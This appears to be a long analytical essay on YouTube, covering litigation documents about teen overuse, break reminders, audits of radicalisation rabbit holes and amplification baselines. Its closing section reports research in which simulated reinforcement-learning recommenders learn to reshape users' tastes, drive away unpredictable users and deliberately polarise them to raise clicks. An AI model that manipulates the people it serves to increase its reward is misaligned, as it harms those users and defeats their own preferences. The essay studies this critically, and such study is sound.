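The 2018 estimate counts heavy users, but doesn't show how many of them wanted to watch less. Its two-hour threshold is also not very high, since the 2025 average that Digital i measured was not far below it, though for a different population. The document containing the 2018 estimate also put the share of teenagers watching past midnight on school nights at about 7%, and said that these "night owls" were 88% more likely to have emotional and behavioural problems. Tech Oversight changes "have" to "develop", which makes a correlation sound like an effect. Troubled teenagers may stay up late for many reasons. The school districts' brief quotes a finding from the same document that is closer to evidence of harm,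 that 30% of users aged 18 to 24 said YouTube had cut into their sleep.

The 2019 papers show a real conflict of aims, but not that the aims were impossible to reconcile. According to the brief, they list habitual heavy use, unintentional use and late-night use as problems that particularly affected people aged 13 to 24. Elsewhere in the same collection, staff proposed new feeds to encourage "more scrolling" and wanted to keep optimising for long viewing sessions.

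The 2024 draft is the most telling of the four, although the caption overstates it. The captioned passage shows where concerns are loudest but does not identify a cause. In another passage, YouTube's own product team names prolonged unintentional use, displacing sleep or time with friends, as one of the two biggest challenges for teenagers' wellbeing on the platform. The word "unintentional" comes close to the definition of a self-control failure. The draft does not indicate how many teenagers this affected.

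The dopamine passage comes from a literature review that Google's user researchers prepared in April 2018. On an early slide, they state that the review combines outside reports, empirical papers and newspaper articles. Its references include a *Guardian* article, a *Huffington Post* piece and a local newspaper's advice on unplugging. The line about "tricks to encourage binge-watching" appears under the heading "Researchers feel that YT is built with the intention of being addictive", which Tech Oversight omits from its quotation. A claim that people who use videos to lift their mood end up watching too much rests on a survey about cat videos. Bloomberg Law's *New Social Media Company Documents Revealed as Case Nears Trial* (2025) reported that lawyers at an October 2025 hearing presented YouTube documents saying that such viewers can become addicted. The review is decent evidence that YouTube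 staff knew of these worries in 2018, but poor evidence that they were correct.

Two other documents are harder for the company to explain. In a 2016 presentation to executives, the team behind the main YouTube app listed "Addictive" among its aspirations for the app, adding that it "should compel users to come back more and more often". The stated aim was more frequent use, not more satisfying use, although product designers sometimes use "addictive" loosely, as television reviewers do. *Double Rainbow*, a 2018 presentation on digital wellbeing, said that YouTube was designed around "increasing users' engagement, not maintaining user's intention".

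The best-known line in the litigation is weaker evidence than either. In 2012 a YouTube employee wrote in an email that the "goal is not viewership, it's viewer addiction". According to Newswav, John Harding, a vice president of engineering, testified that the email was about an app for making videos, which "was built for creators". He said the sentence therefore made no sense, and he wasn't sure the app had ever been released. His explanation doesn't account for the word "viewer", but it does mean that the email can't show what the recommender was for, although the school districts cite it in their argument about the recommendation algorithm.

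Google replied that "cherry-picked, decade-old excerpts" misrepresent its work, and that the documents prove its teams look for problems in order to fix them. The complaint about age is fair for the 2012 email but not for a 2024 draft. The second point has some merit, because a company that never studied the problem would have produced fewer such documents. Wellbeing staff wrote several of these papers to argue for changes, and YouTube introduced break reminders in the same year as the 2018 strategy.

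### The evidence on K.G.M.

Luis Li, a lawyer for YouTube, told the jury in his opening statement that Kaley G.M., the young woman whose case brought Goodrow to the witness stand, had averaged 29 minutes a day on YouTube over five years. Her daily average on Shorts, he said, was 1 minute and 14 seconds. He said that she had testified she was not addicted to YouTube, and that about 10,000 pages of medical records contained no example of an addiction to it. Their only mention of YouTube was of a video she used to help her sleep when anxious. Li added that neither her father nor her therapist saw her as an addict (Bloomberg Law, *YouTube Lawyer Sees No Addiction From Half Hour of Videos*, 2026).

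The average rules out steady heavy use over those five years, at least on the accounts it covers, but not occasional long sessions. Twenty-nine minutes a day could mean half an hour each evening or nearly three and a half hours every Saturday. The five years also leave out most of her childhood. She began using YouTube at six, and Mark Lanier, her lawyer, said she had posted 284 videos there before she left elementary school. In a related case against Snapchat's owner, the plaintiff's lawyers disputed a very low usage figure, arguing that he probably had other accounts.

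Daniel's half-hour shows why a low total doesn't rule out harm, though it doesn't prove harm either. K.G.M. testified that she was not addicted, which is more relevant to compulsive use than the number of minutes but not conclusive, because people can fail to recognise an addiction. Schmidt, for Meta, pointed to emotional abuse, bullying and a volatile home life as other sources of her difficulties. The jury later found both companies liable, with YouTube bearing 30% of the responsibility, Newswav reported.

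Lanier also pressed Goodrow on features that Lanier said drew people onto a "treadmill of continuous checking". Goodrow answered, "We don't want anybody to be addicted to anything," according to Channels TV. He agreed that children should not lose sleep because of YouTube and said the company had introduced timers and prompts to take breaks for this reason.

### Whether reminders and timers work

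YouTube launched an opt-in "take a break" reminder in 2018. By 2020 it had sent more than three billion of them and had added a bedtime reminder, according to Fast Company Middle East. Since 2021 both have been on by default for users aged 13 to 17. YouTube says teenagers now get a break reminder every 60 minutes and a bedtime reminder set for 10 p.m. to 6 a.m., with a warning half an hour beforehand.

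The figure of three billion reminders sent doesn't show whether anyone went to bed. When lawyers asked whether people closed the app after a reminder, a YouTube witness replied, "We don't track that," and called the answer "unknowable", according to the school districts' brief. That is surprising, because YouTube can detect a few extra seconds of viewing. In the 2018 estimate, about 7% of teenagers watched past midnight on school nights. By the standard formula for sample sizes, a test able to detect a fall from 7% to 6.5% would need about 84,000 teenagers, half of them with the bedtime reminder. YouTube estimates that it has 69 million teenage users, far more than the test would need.

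The company checked how its wellbeing tools affected its business. For a feature that bundled notifications into one daily message, its success criteria included a "neutral" effect on watch time. A tool that reduced unwanted viewing across the platform would have failed that criterion. The criterion may have been innocent, since few people had switched the feature on and a large effect would have suggested a fault.

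The brief also criticises the design of the reminders. The early break reminder highlighted "dismiss", and the bedtime version offered "dismiss" or "snooze" but no button to close YouTube. In 2021 an employee wrote that a project to help with late-night use "wasn't as high a ROI" as some alternatives. Tech Oversight presents this as proof that children's sleep wasn't profitable enough. The employee may have meant financial return, or the benefit to viewers for a given amount of engineering work, which a wellbeing team might well use to rank its projects.

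Independent researchers have tested similar prompts. Meinhardt and colleagues monitored 104 people for seven days as they used TikTok, Instagram, Facebook and YouTube Shorts on Android phones. Whenever someone had scrolled for 15 minutes, the researchers' app did one of three things at random: it showed a pop-up suggesting a break, made the video harder to see, or made the phone vibrate. The last two effects grew stronger over three and a half minutes.

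The pop-up prompt got people to stop soonest, but their opinion of it fell quickly if they didn't act on it at once. The fading picture kept its ratings for longest. The kind of prompt mattered little to people with low impulsivity. Highly impulsive people responded best to the pop-up, perhaps because they needed a clear signal. Where they were and what they were doing made little difference.

This is modestly encouraging for YouTube's reminders, which resemble the pop-up. But every long session ended in one of the three prompts, so the study shows which worked best but not how much any of them reduced viewing compared with no prompt. A week is also too short to tell whether people would learn to swipe the message away, as users of other timers often do. The Chinese celebrity campaign suggests that a bedtime message can even increase late-night use.

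Other prompts don't use a message. In *Seeing Your Mindless Face*, researchers showed people a live image of themselves as they scrolled, on the theory that this would remind them of their intentions. The image helped them stop voluntarily. Many viewers might refuse to leave a camera running for this purpose.

Timers on Shorts are stricter than reminders because they limit the feed itself. Parents of teenagers with supervised accounts can set how long their child may scroll through Shorts, and YouTube has announced an option to set the limit to zero, for example during homework. A zero limit blocks the Shorts feed but leaves the rest of YouTube available, so a pupil can still look up a chemistry lesson. Teenagers can get around the limit by signing out or opening another account. It also would not affect Daniel, who watches ordinary videos in bed.

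## Amplification and rabbit holes

Ranking affects what people watch as well as how long they watch. Critics accuse YouTube's recommender of amplifying extreme videos and of gradually leading viewers from ordinary videos to extreme ones. These are different claims, and each depends on a comparison that critics often leave out.

### Amplified compared with what

Amplification is the extra exposure that ranking gives some content relative to a stated baseline. If conspiracy videos make up 3% of a platform's recommendations, the choice of baseline determines whether that counts as amplification.

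| Baseline | Conspiracy videos' share | Recommendations relative to the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| A feed of subscribed channels only | 2% | 1.5 times as many, so amplified |
| A list of the most-viewed videos | 4% | 0.75 times as many, so reduced |

A critic could quote the first row and the platform the second, and both would be right. Neither baseline is neutral, because past recommendations helped determine which channels people subscribe to and which videos have the most views. A random sample of uploads would avoid that problem but would make almost everything people watch look amplified, because the most-watched 1% of YouTube's videos get 91% of viewing time, according to Omdia's figures.

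To learn whether the recommender causes people to watch extreme videos, researchers need to know what the same people would have watched without it. *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data* (2015) explains why counting clicks on recommendations doesn't show this. Someone who clicks on a recommended far-right video may already have been looking for one.

### Four explanations for one viewing history

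Suppose a man watches mainstream news in January and mostly far-right channels in June. At least four things could explain the change, and several could be true at once.

| Term | What happens | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Amplification | Ranking gives far-right videos extra exposure | Their share of recommendations is higher than their share under a stated baseline |
| Filter bubble | Personalised ranking shows him mostly what fits his past viewing | Accounts with different histories get different videos, and each sees little of what the other sees |
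| Rabbit hole | Recommendations lead him to steadily narrower or more extreme material | Following them brings more and more extreme videos, beyond what he would have chosen himself |
| Self-selection | He looks for the material himself | He watches just as much when the recommender doesn't offer it, using search, subscriptions or links |

Suppose researchers could score each video's extremity from 0 to 10. A viewer who watches videos that score 6 and keeps being recommended others that score 6 is in a filter bubble. A viewer whose recommendations go from 2 to 4 to 7 is in a rabbit hole if, without them, he would have kept watching videos that score 2. If a viewer's recommendations stay at 4 while he searches for videos that score 8, he is selecting extreme material himself, and the recommender is steering him toward milder videos.

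### The radicalisation claim of 2018 and 2019

Guillaume Chaslot, a former Google engineer who had worked on YouTube's recommender, wrote a program to find out where its suggestions led. According to The Guardian's *Fiction is outperforming reality* (2018), the program searched for a word, chose a starting video and followed several layers of "up next" suggestions. It had no viewing history, so the recommendations it recorded were not personalised.

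The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci brought the issue to a wide audience in March 2018 with a New York Times essay, *YouTube, the Great Radicalizer*. Tufekci (2018) wrote that after she watched videos of Donald Trump's rallies, YouTube began to recommend and autoplay white supremacist rants and Holocaust denial. She opened another account, watched videos of Hillary Clinton and Bernie Sanders, and soon got left-wing conspiracy videos. Videos about vegetarianism led to videos about veganism, and videos about jogging led to videos about ultramarathons. She concluded that YouTube might be "one of the most powerful radicalizing instruments of the 21st century".

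Her explanation was that Google earns more when people stay longer, and that the algorithm seemed to have learned that people are drawn to content more extreme than what they started with. Ranking by watch time could plausibly produce this result without anyone at YouTube intending it.

Tufekci's evidence was much weaker than her conclusion. Morris (2018), in *How YouTube Pushes Viewers Towards Extremism*, called her test unscientific, though he noted that a Wall Street Journal investigation had reached similar conclusions. Chaslot's program had also found that in the run-up to the 2016 election, YouTube was many times more likely to recommend a pro-Trump video, whether the program started from a pro-Clinton video or a pro-Trump one. But pro-Trump videos may have been more numerous or more popular, and Tufekci's essay gives no baseline for comparison. She also cites the researcher Jonathan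 Albright, who searched for "crisis actor", a term from a conspiracy theory about school shootings, and followed the suggestions to a network of about 9,000 related videos. Since he began with the conspiracy theory, this looks more like a filter bubble than a rabbit hole.

Kevin Roose's *The Making of a YouTube Radical*, published in The New York Times in June 2019, illustrated the rabbit-hole claim with the story of Caleb Cain. The Press Democrat's *West Virginia man mesmerized by extremists on YouTube* describes Cain as a liberal college dropout who got drawn into far-right politics through the site. "I fell down the alt-right rabbit hole," Cain said. He rejected the movement nearly five years after discovering it. One man's account can show that such a path exists, but not how many people take it or whether he would have found those channels without recommendations.

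Roose also quoted Minmin Chen, who led the work on the REINFORCE recommender. New Statesman repeated her remark that "we can really lead the users towards a different state" and treated it as sinister. But in reinforcement learning, "state" is a technical term for the situation the software is responding to, here the viewer's current interests. Chen was contrasting broadening those interests with recommending familiar content. Broadening interests could still lead some viewers to harmful content, but her remark isn't evidence that it did.

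### Fewer recommendations for "borderline" videos

On 25 January 2019, YouTube announced that it would recommend less "borderline" content, meaning videos that come close to breaking its rules. Kelleher (2019) reported in *Up Next* that the announcement came a day after a BuzzFeed feature on the subject. The change also covered harmful misinformation, and YouTube's examples were fake miracle cures, claims that the earth is flat and blatantly false claims about 9/11. YouTube said the policy would affect less than 1% of videos. These would stay on the site, and could still appear in search results and in recommendations to a channel's subscribers. YouTube identifies borderline videos using models trained on ratings from its evaluators and doctors, with up to nine opinions on each rated video.

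By mid-2019, watch time for this material from recommendations had fallen by over 50% in the United States, according to YouTube's *Our ongoing work to tackle hate*. In December, YouTube's *The Four Rs of Responsibility, Part 2* reported a 70% fall after more than 30 changes. The 70% figure counts only recommendations from channels the viewer doesn't subscribe to, and compares 28 days in September and October with January.

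A 70% fall in viewing of borderline videos through recommendations to non-subscribers doesn't necessarily mean a 70% fall in all viewing of those videos. If the videos got 100 hours of viewing, 40 of them through these recommendations, cutting those 40 hours by 70% would remove 28 hours and leave 72 in total. YouTube didn't publish the actual proportions or a list of the videos. It also compared two periods rather than two randomly assigned groups, so changes in the news or in what creators uploaded could account for part of the fall.

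Even so, a 70% fall is hard to explain if the recommender had never contributed much. If the policy caused most of the fall, recommendations to non-subscribers had been producing up to three times as much of this viewing as they did afterwards. YouTube stressed that the total was small, and that borderline videos and harmful misinformation together got less daily watch time than meditation videos.

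### Automated accounts

An audit is an outside study of what a platform's recommender shows. In the simplest kind, researchers use software to simulate viewers, collecting recommendations and following them. They can repeat the process thousands of times and know exactly what each simulated viewer watched, but they can't learn this way what a real person would have clicked.

*Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube* (Horta Ribeiro, Ottoni and colleagues, 2019) uses more than two million recommendations, collected without personalisation between May and July 2019. It sorts political channels into three groups: the alt-right, which openly promotes white supremacist ideas; the "alt-lite", which denies supporting white supremacy but often flirts with its ideas; and the "Intellectual Dark Web", a loose set of academics and podcasters who discuss controversial subjects. It also includes large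 media channels for comparison.

They then simulated 10,000 viewers from each starting group, who each followed five recommendations at random. At the time, YouTube recommended channels as well as videos. Of the viewers who started from the alt-lite, about 4% came across an alt-right channel through channel recommendations, but only about 0.05% through video recommendations. Even the 0.05% is probably too high, because the simulation kept viewers within the channels studied, while more than three-quarters of the real video recommendations led elsewhere.

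The same study used more than 72 million comments to follow people over several years. Of those who commented on only a few alt-right videos in 2018, 23.3% had earlier commented only on alt-lite videos and 7.6% only on Intellectual Dark Web videos. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues consider this strong evidence that people were radicalising on YouTube, but say it reveals little about why this happened.

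The study also doesn't show that a large share of alt-lite viewers moved to the alt-right. If 5,000 people comment on alt-right videos and 23.3% of them came from an alt-lite audience of 100,000, about 1,165 people moved, or 1.2% of that audience. The study shows that commenters moved between these communities, but recommendations, friends, other websites or news events could all have led them there.

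Audits that use software without a viewing history miss any effect of personalisation. Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues (2023) therefore trained 100,000 automated accounts for *Auditing YouTube’s recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations*. Each account watched 100 videos for 30 seconds each, all from one of five political positions ranging from very left to very right. It then recorded its home page and followed a trail of 20 "up next" videos.

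The researchers measured a video's slant by checking which well-known political figures its sharers followed on Twitter:

Slant = (*R* − *L*)/(*R* + *L*)

*R* and *L* are the numbers of right-wing and left-wing figures that the sharers followed. If they followed 80 on the right and 20 on the left, the video scores 0.6, which puts it at the edge of "very right".

The home pages looked like partial filter bubbles. The first recommendation was very right for 65.5% of the very-right accounts and very left for 58% of the very-left ones. But it came from the right for about 16% of the very-left accounts, and from the left for about 8% of the very-right accounts.

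There was little sign of a rabbit hole. Along the trail, the average slant moved from 0.77 to 0.79 for very-right accounts and from −0.75 to −0.79 for very-left accounts. These changes are statistically significant because the sample is so large, but Haroon and colleagues call them small. *YouTube, The Great Radicalizer* (Haroon, Chhabra and colleagues, 2022), an earlier version of the paper, said in its summary that YouTube directs users to "increasingly radical content". The published version reports no meaningful increase in ideological extremity.

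Recommendations to channels listed as "problematic" rose from 1.2% at the first step to 2.5% at the tenth, then fell again. Overall, 36.1% of accounts encountered at least one. A share this large can arise without escalation, since a constant 2% chance at each of 20 steps would give an account a 33% chance of encountering at least one. The list is also broad, and includes socialist and religious conservative channels as well as white nationalist ones.

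Unlike most viewers, these accounts watched only political videos from one part of the spectrum, then accepted every suggestion. They were also logged out, and other researchers later found in tests that YouTube's recommendations respond differently to viewing history when a user is logged in.

### Records of what people watched

Another kind of audit follows real people. In *Examining the consumption of radical content on YouTube*, Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2020) used browsing records from 309,813 Americans between January 2016 and December 2019. Most of these records predate YouTube's changes, so they are the best evidence from the period that Tufekci and Roose were writing about.

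Between 2016 and 2019, far-right channels' share of viewing time rose from 0.17% to 0.30%, and the share for "anti-woke" channels, which the researchers define by their opposition to progressive politics, rose from 0.31% to 1.02%. Viewers also engaged more than usual with far-right and anti-woke videos, which fits Tufekci's account of why a system that ranks by watch time might favour them.

But within a single session, viewing did not become more extreme on average. Far-right viewers reached these videos by many routes, and they also read far-right material on other websites. Hosseinmardi and colleagues concluded that their viewing mostly reflected their own preferences.

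The records show what people clicked but not what YouTube offered them. If it constantly offered extreme videos and most people ignored them, the data would look much the same. Averages can also hide a small group that moved towards extremes, and recommendations may have helped form the tastes that people later showed elsewhere.

Chen, Nyhan and colleagues (2022) addressed part of this gap in *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users* by also recording recommendations. Between July and December 2020, 1,181 American volunteers used a browser extension that logged the videos they watched and the suggestions beside each one. The team looked for "alternative" channels, which try to make discredited views respectable, and for more extreme channels, such as those of white supremacists.

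Only 15% of participants watched any alternative videos, and 6% watched any extremist ones. 0.6% of participants accounted for 80% of the time spent on extremist videos. Most views came from people who already subscribed to at least one channel of the same kind, and about half of the views followed a visit to a page outside YouTube. People who had scored high on hostility towards women in a 2018 survey watched much more of both kinds of video.

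Chen and colleagues also defined rabbit holes in a way that let them count cases. They started with every visit that followed a recommendation to an alternative or extremist video, then added three conditions, one at a time.

| Condition added | Share of all video visits | Share of participants |
|---|---|---|
| Followed a recommendation to an alternative or extremist video | 0.17% | 7.3% |
| The video came from a more extreme type of channel than the previous one | 0.07% | 5.4% |
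| The viewer did not subscribe to that channel | 0.02% | 4.7% |
| The viewer did not subscribe to any channel of that type | 0.01% | 3.0% |

Visits that met all four conditions and ended at an extremist channel were rarer still. They made up 0.002% of visits and involved 1% of participants, equivalent to about 12 people in this sample, so the estimate is very uncertain.

These conditions capture a single jump to more extreme material, whether or not it is part of a longer series of jumps. They also exclude anyone who had already subscribed. A viewer who subscribed to an extremist channel in 2018 after recommendations led them there would appear, in 2020, to have sought it out themselves. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that vulnerable viewers may have radicalised before the study, and they call their figures a lower bound.

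YouTube's recommendations created something like a filter bubble for people already watching extremist videos. Beside these videos, 54.3% of the recommendations shown led to other extremist or alternative videos, compared with 73.8% of the recommendations viewers followed. This difference suggests that viewers were choosing the more extreme options, though part of it may come from the order of the list, since people tend to click what is near the top.

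### Bots that copy a person, then stop

A third method tries to separate the viewer's choices from the recommender's. For Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, the researchers took the viewing histories of 125 real people, most of them heavy viewers of far-right news. In early 2023 they ran each history through four automated accounts:

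1. All four accounts watch the same 60 videos from the person's history, so YouTube has the same evidence about each of them.
2. One account goes on to watch the next 60 videos that the person really watched.
3. The others watch 60 videos that YouTube recommends. One always takes the top "up next" video, one picks at random from the list beside the video, and one picks at random from the home page.
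4. The researchers score each video's political slant and compare the averages.

Suppose the next videos the person chooses average 0.20 on a scale where zero is neutral and higher numbers are further right. If the account that follows recommendations averages 0.08, the recommender is pulling this viewer towards the centre. If it averages 0.30, the recommender is amplifying extreme material relative to the person's own choices.

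The researchers found that recommendations pulled towards the centre. For centrist viewers the accounts differed little, but for heavy far-right viewers the recommended videos were clearly more moderate than the ones they had watched. Each far-right video among the first 60 widened the gap with the "up next" account by about 0.003, so thirty of them would widen it by about 0.09, slightly more than one standard deviation of the scores. The home page gave the most moderate recommendations of the three sources. An extra experiment with far-left viewers gave similar results.

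In a second experiment, accounts watched 30 videos from a far-right viewer's history and then switched to a centrist's. Far-right suggestions disappeared from the list beside the video within 30 to 40 videos of the switch, but a few still appeared on the home page after 90. When the accounts had watched 120 far-right videos before switching, the home page took longer to adjust, while the list beside the video adapted about as quickly as before. Someone who loses interest in such material may therefore keep seeing it on the home page for some time.

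This design addresses a better question than the earlier audits did, but its baseline includes the effects of past recommendations. The histories come from people who had been using YouTube, perhaps for years, and some of the videos in them were recommended. If earlier recommendations had given a man a taste for far-right videos, that taste would be counted as his own preference. The comparison shows that following the recommender blindly in 2023 led to more moderate viewing than continuing as these people did, but it can't show how they came to watch far-right videos in the first place.

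The study also has practical limits. Its data came from desktop computers, and its accounts compressed months of viewing into two or three days. It scored whole channels rather than individual videos, and dropped the 20% of videos that had no score.

### Why the results seem to conflict

The audits studied different versions of YouTube and asked different questions about it.

| Study | System studied | Who or what was watching | Comparison | Main result |
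|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horta Ribeiro and colleagues | 2019 | Simulated viewers with no history | Where five recommendations lead | Alt-right channels reachable, mostly through channel recommendations |
| Hosseinmardi and colleagues, browsing records | 2016–2019 | 309,813 Americans | Earlier and later viewing | No average drift to extremes within sessions |
| Chen and colleagues | 2020 | 1,181 volunteers | Recommendations shown and followed | Jumps to more extreme channels rare among non-subscribers |
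| Haroon and colleagues | By early 2022 | 100,000 trained accounts | Early and late steps of a trail | More problematic channels, hardly any rise in slant |
| Hosseinmardi and colleagues, copied histories | 2023 | Bots based on 125 people | Recommendations and the person's own choices | Recommendations more moderate |

Haroon's 2.5% and Chen's 0.01% measure different things, so both could be accurate for the same recommender. Haroon's figure is the share of suggestions that led to a broad set of channels, for accounts that accepted every suggestion. Chen's is the share of everything people watched that came from following a recommendation to a more extreme channel than the one they were on, of a type they had not subscribed to. It also covers a narrower set of channels.

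The 2023 results can also be true together. A recommender can create a partial filter bubble by matching a very-right viewer's home page to their politics, and still show that viewer more moderate videos than they would have picked themselves.

Researchers also disagree about whether YouTube favours one political side. Haroon and colleagues found that accounts trained on an equal mix of left-wing and right-wing videos got recommendations that leaned heavily to the right. Another 2023 audit found a lean to the left, even for accounts with no viewing history. The results may depend on how researchers measure slant and on which videos are available. Claims of political bias therefore need a baseline, just as claims of amplification do.

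*Systematic review*, which surveys research on YouTube recommendations and problematic content, concludes that the recommender "can facilitate pathways" to such content. That is a reasonable reading of the automated audits, which are good at showing what the recommender can do. Researchers need records of real viewers to estimate how often it leads people to such content.

### Tracking across websites

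Most of these audits considered only what an account had watched on YouTube. Google also collects data about people's visits to other websites, and its privacy policy allows it to use this for recommendations. *Auditing the Impact of Cross-Site Web Tracking on YouTube* (Chouaki, Nazir and Siby, March 2026) reports early results from an experiment on whether this data affects what YouTube shows.

One study used 100 automated browsers, which first played a sports video so that YouTube would fill the home page. Over the next five days, most opened 20 news articles a day, with different groups opening left-wing, right-wing, extreme or false stories. Some were Chrome browsers, which allowed tracking, and others were Brave browsers, which blocked it.

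In Chrome, the recommendations became more similar to claims that fact-checkers had labelled false, by an average of 0.0134 on a scale from −1 to 1. This similarity did not rise in Brave. The results suggest that reading news elsewhere can influence YouTube's recommendations, though the effect is small and the researchers have not yet reported on political slant.

The software compared a video's title and transcript with the wording of false claims, so a video debunking a claim could score as highly as one repeating it. Any shift from sport to news would probably raise the score too. A higher score therefore doesn't show that YouTube recommended more falsehoods. Comparing the browsers that visited false stories with those that visited ordinary news would help to separate these explanations.

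### Shorts, TikTok and teenage accounts

These audits covered YouTube's home page and the suggestions beside its videos, mostly on desktop computers. None covered Shorts, TikTok or accounts registered to teenagers, so their reassuring findings may not apply to those.

In an endless feed, the viewer sees at least the beginning of every video the system picks. Viewers also get through a series of recommendations much faster when the videos are short. Watching 20 videos for 20 seconds each takes less than seven minutes, while watching 20 ten-minute videos takes more than three hours. The platform can also learn from how long someone hesitates before swiping, even if they hesitated out of horror.

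Political slant is also the wrong measure for videos about self-harm or eating disorders. For these topics, a filter bubble may matter more than a rabbit hole, because a teenager may come to harm from seeing many similar videos even if none is more extreme than the last. Fifty mild diet videos in an evening could be worse for someone with an eating disorder than one shocking video.

To audit this risk well, researchers would register many accounts as 13-year-olds and randomly assign them to linger on either diet videos or unrelated ones, such as football videos. Comparing the two groups would show how strongly the feed responds to brief interest. Researchers would also need to know how often real teenagers linger on diet videos, since an automated account can be programmed to do so every time. The platforms already have those viewing records, but collecting them for research raises privacy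 problems.

### What remains of the rabbit-hole claim

The evidence does not support the claim that YouTube routinely leads ordinary viewers to extremism. Chen and colleagues found few cases of even one step in this process in 2020, and the copied histories suggest that by 2023 the recommender was more likely to move heavy far-right viewers towards the centre. The evidence for 2016 to 2019 is weaker, but the browsing records show no general drift towards extremes.

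The evidence supports the narrower claim that YouTube's recommender gave people who were already watching extreme channels more of the same, and occasionally introduced such channels to people who had not subscribed to any. On a platform this large, even occasional introductions can reach many people. If the 1% in Chen's study held for 250 million adults, recommendations would have taken 2.5 million of them to an extremist channel within about five months. Most may have closed the video at once, and those who kept watching were not necessarily persuaded. The experiments in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* provide evidence on whether watching recommended videos changes people's views.

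Outside researchers may never be able to test the claim about the older system properly, because they cannot recreate YouTube as it was before 2019. If YouTube has kept its logs, it could check how people who subscribed to extremist channels in those years first found them, and how many had followed a recommendation from milder content.

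## Influence on viewers' tastes and political opinions

The audits could not show how much earlier recommendations had shaped viewers' tastes. A preference shift is a change in what a viewer wants, caused by the system's recommendations. If such shifts are common, a platform that gives people exactly what they want may also have helped shape those wants.

### Learning a taste, serving it and changing it

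A man clicks on a chess video, and three months later he watches chess every evening. The recommender may have detected an interest he already had, perhaps from playing since childhood, or the videos it recommended may have created a new one.

The platform's records would look much the same either way, with a few clicks at first and many later. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers could ask people about their interests beforehand. They could also withhold chess videos from a randomly chosen group and find out later how many of them wanted to watch chess. Luo, Yao and Zhang could not fully separate the two explanations in their study of the Chinese bedtime campaign.

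### When it pays to change a taste

If a recommender adds up rewards over many videos, as YouTube's reinforcement learning system does, shaping a viewer's tastes now might greatly increase its total reward. Shaping tastes for later has no benefit if the recommender counts only the next video.

Suppose calm videos always hold a viewer for 10 minutes. Videos of commentators shouting at each other hold her for only 6 minutes the first time, but that is enough to give her the taste, and each later one holds her for 16. If the discount factor is γ, the two strategies are worth:

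Calm videos only = 10 + 10γ + 10γ² + … = 10/(1 − γ)

Creating the taste = 6 + 16γ + 16γ² + … = 6 + 16γ/(1 − γ)

Multiplying both by (1 − γ) shows that creating the taste is worth more when 6 + 10γ > 10, or γ > 0.4.

| Discount factor | Calm videos only | Creating the taste |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 6 |
| 0.3 | 14.3 | 12.9 |
| 0.4 | 16.7 | 16.7 |
| 0.9 | 100 | 150 |

Most tastes take longer to acquire. If the viewer must first watch *n* of the 6-minute videos, the condition becomes γⁿ > 0.4, where γ is the discount factor. This requires γ to be above 0.91 for ten videos and above 0.98 for fifty, so a system benefits from slow persuasion only if it gives enough weight to rewards many videos ahead.

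To do this, the software only has to detect from its data that people who see the second kind of video tend to watch for longer afterwards. It doesn't need any concept of taste or persuasion. The calculation would give the same result for any genre with the same effect on viewing time, whether or not viewers were better off.

Optimising only for short-term results removes some of these incentives but leaves others. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) give the example of clickbait, which wins the next click but reduces the viewer's trust in the platform. A system optimised only for the short term doesn't account for that loss of trust. They note that avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer time horizons.

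### What simulated recommenders learned to do

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) point out in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* that a system that predicts clicks can improve either by making better predictions or by changing its users so that they are easier to predict. They built a toy model of a news site in which seeing an article raised a reader's interest in its topic, and readers who disliked the top article visited less often.

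The researchers then compared ordinary training with a method that trains 20 recommenders side by side and, every ten steps, replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. The second method produced accurate predictions sooner, but it also changed the mix of readers faster, and their interests both faster and further. Driving away unpredictable readers also improved a recommender's score, and after a few hundred steps usually only one type of reader was left.

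Long A/B tests could have a similar effect, although Krueger and colleagues did not study them. Each viewer sees the same version throughout the test, so a version that makes its viewers easier to please will do better as the test goes on. Engineers will then launch that version without knowing why it did better.

Krueger and colleagues also found that setting software to ignore future rewards doesn't always work. In one test, one option earned an extra half point immediately but reduced the next round's reward by a full point. Software that counts only immediate reward should always take the extra half point, but in three of five runs, a common learning algorithm declined it 80–90% of the time. The algorithm's past and present choices were correlated, so it credited declining with rewards that came from the previous round's choice. Moving each recommender between different groups of users,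 so that none could benefit from changing its own users, fixed the problem in these simple tests but not on the toy news site.

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) compared short-sighted and long-term recommenders on simulated people whose tastes could drift. People with some tastes chose more predictably than others, so they were easier to please. The researchers scored each recommender's choices by three sets of tastes: the tastes people had at the time, the tastes they started with, and the tastes they would have developed if the recommendations had been random.

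| Simulated recommender | Current tastes | Original tastes | Tastes under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term, with a penalty for shifting tastes | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term system scored highest when judged by people's current tastes, because it had given nearly everyone the same easily satisfied tastes. Its choices had slightly negative value when judged by people's original tastes. The short-sighted system changed tastes in the same direction, but less. The penalty largely solved the problem but reduced engagement by about 30%. Carroll and colleagues call this reduction slight, but a company that launches changes for gains of 0.1% would probably consider it large.

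In the third simulation, the software learned to provoke simulated users as part of its strategy. In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) define "user tampering" as recommending something that the system would not have recommended if recommendations had no effect on what people want. Their software made 30 recommendations to each simulated user, choosing a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source each time. Based on some research on social media, Kasirzadeh and Evans assumed that seeing the other side's articles makes people more attached to their own side.

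In one simulation, a user began by clicking 40% of left-wing articles and 10% of the rest. The recommendation software spent roughly the first quarter of the session learning her preferences. In the second quarter it showed her mostly right-wing articles, which she rarely clicked but which hardened her left-wing views. For the rest of the session it showed her left-wing articles, which she now clicked more often. It did the reverse with right-wing users, and it did not try to shift centrists because it could not polarise them in this simulation. A much simpler rule, which tried sources at random and then stuck with the most popular, got about as many clicks. The software still arrived at the polarising strategy each time the researchers retrained it.

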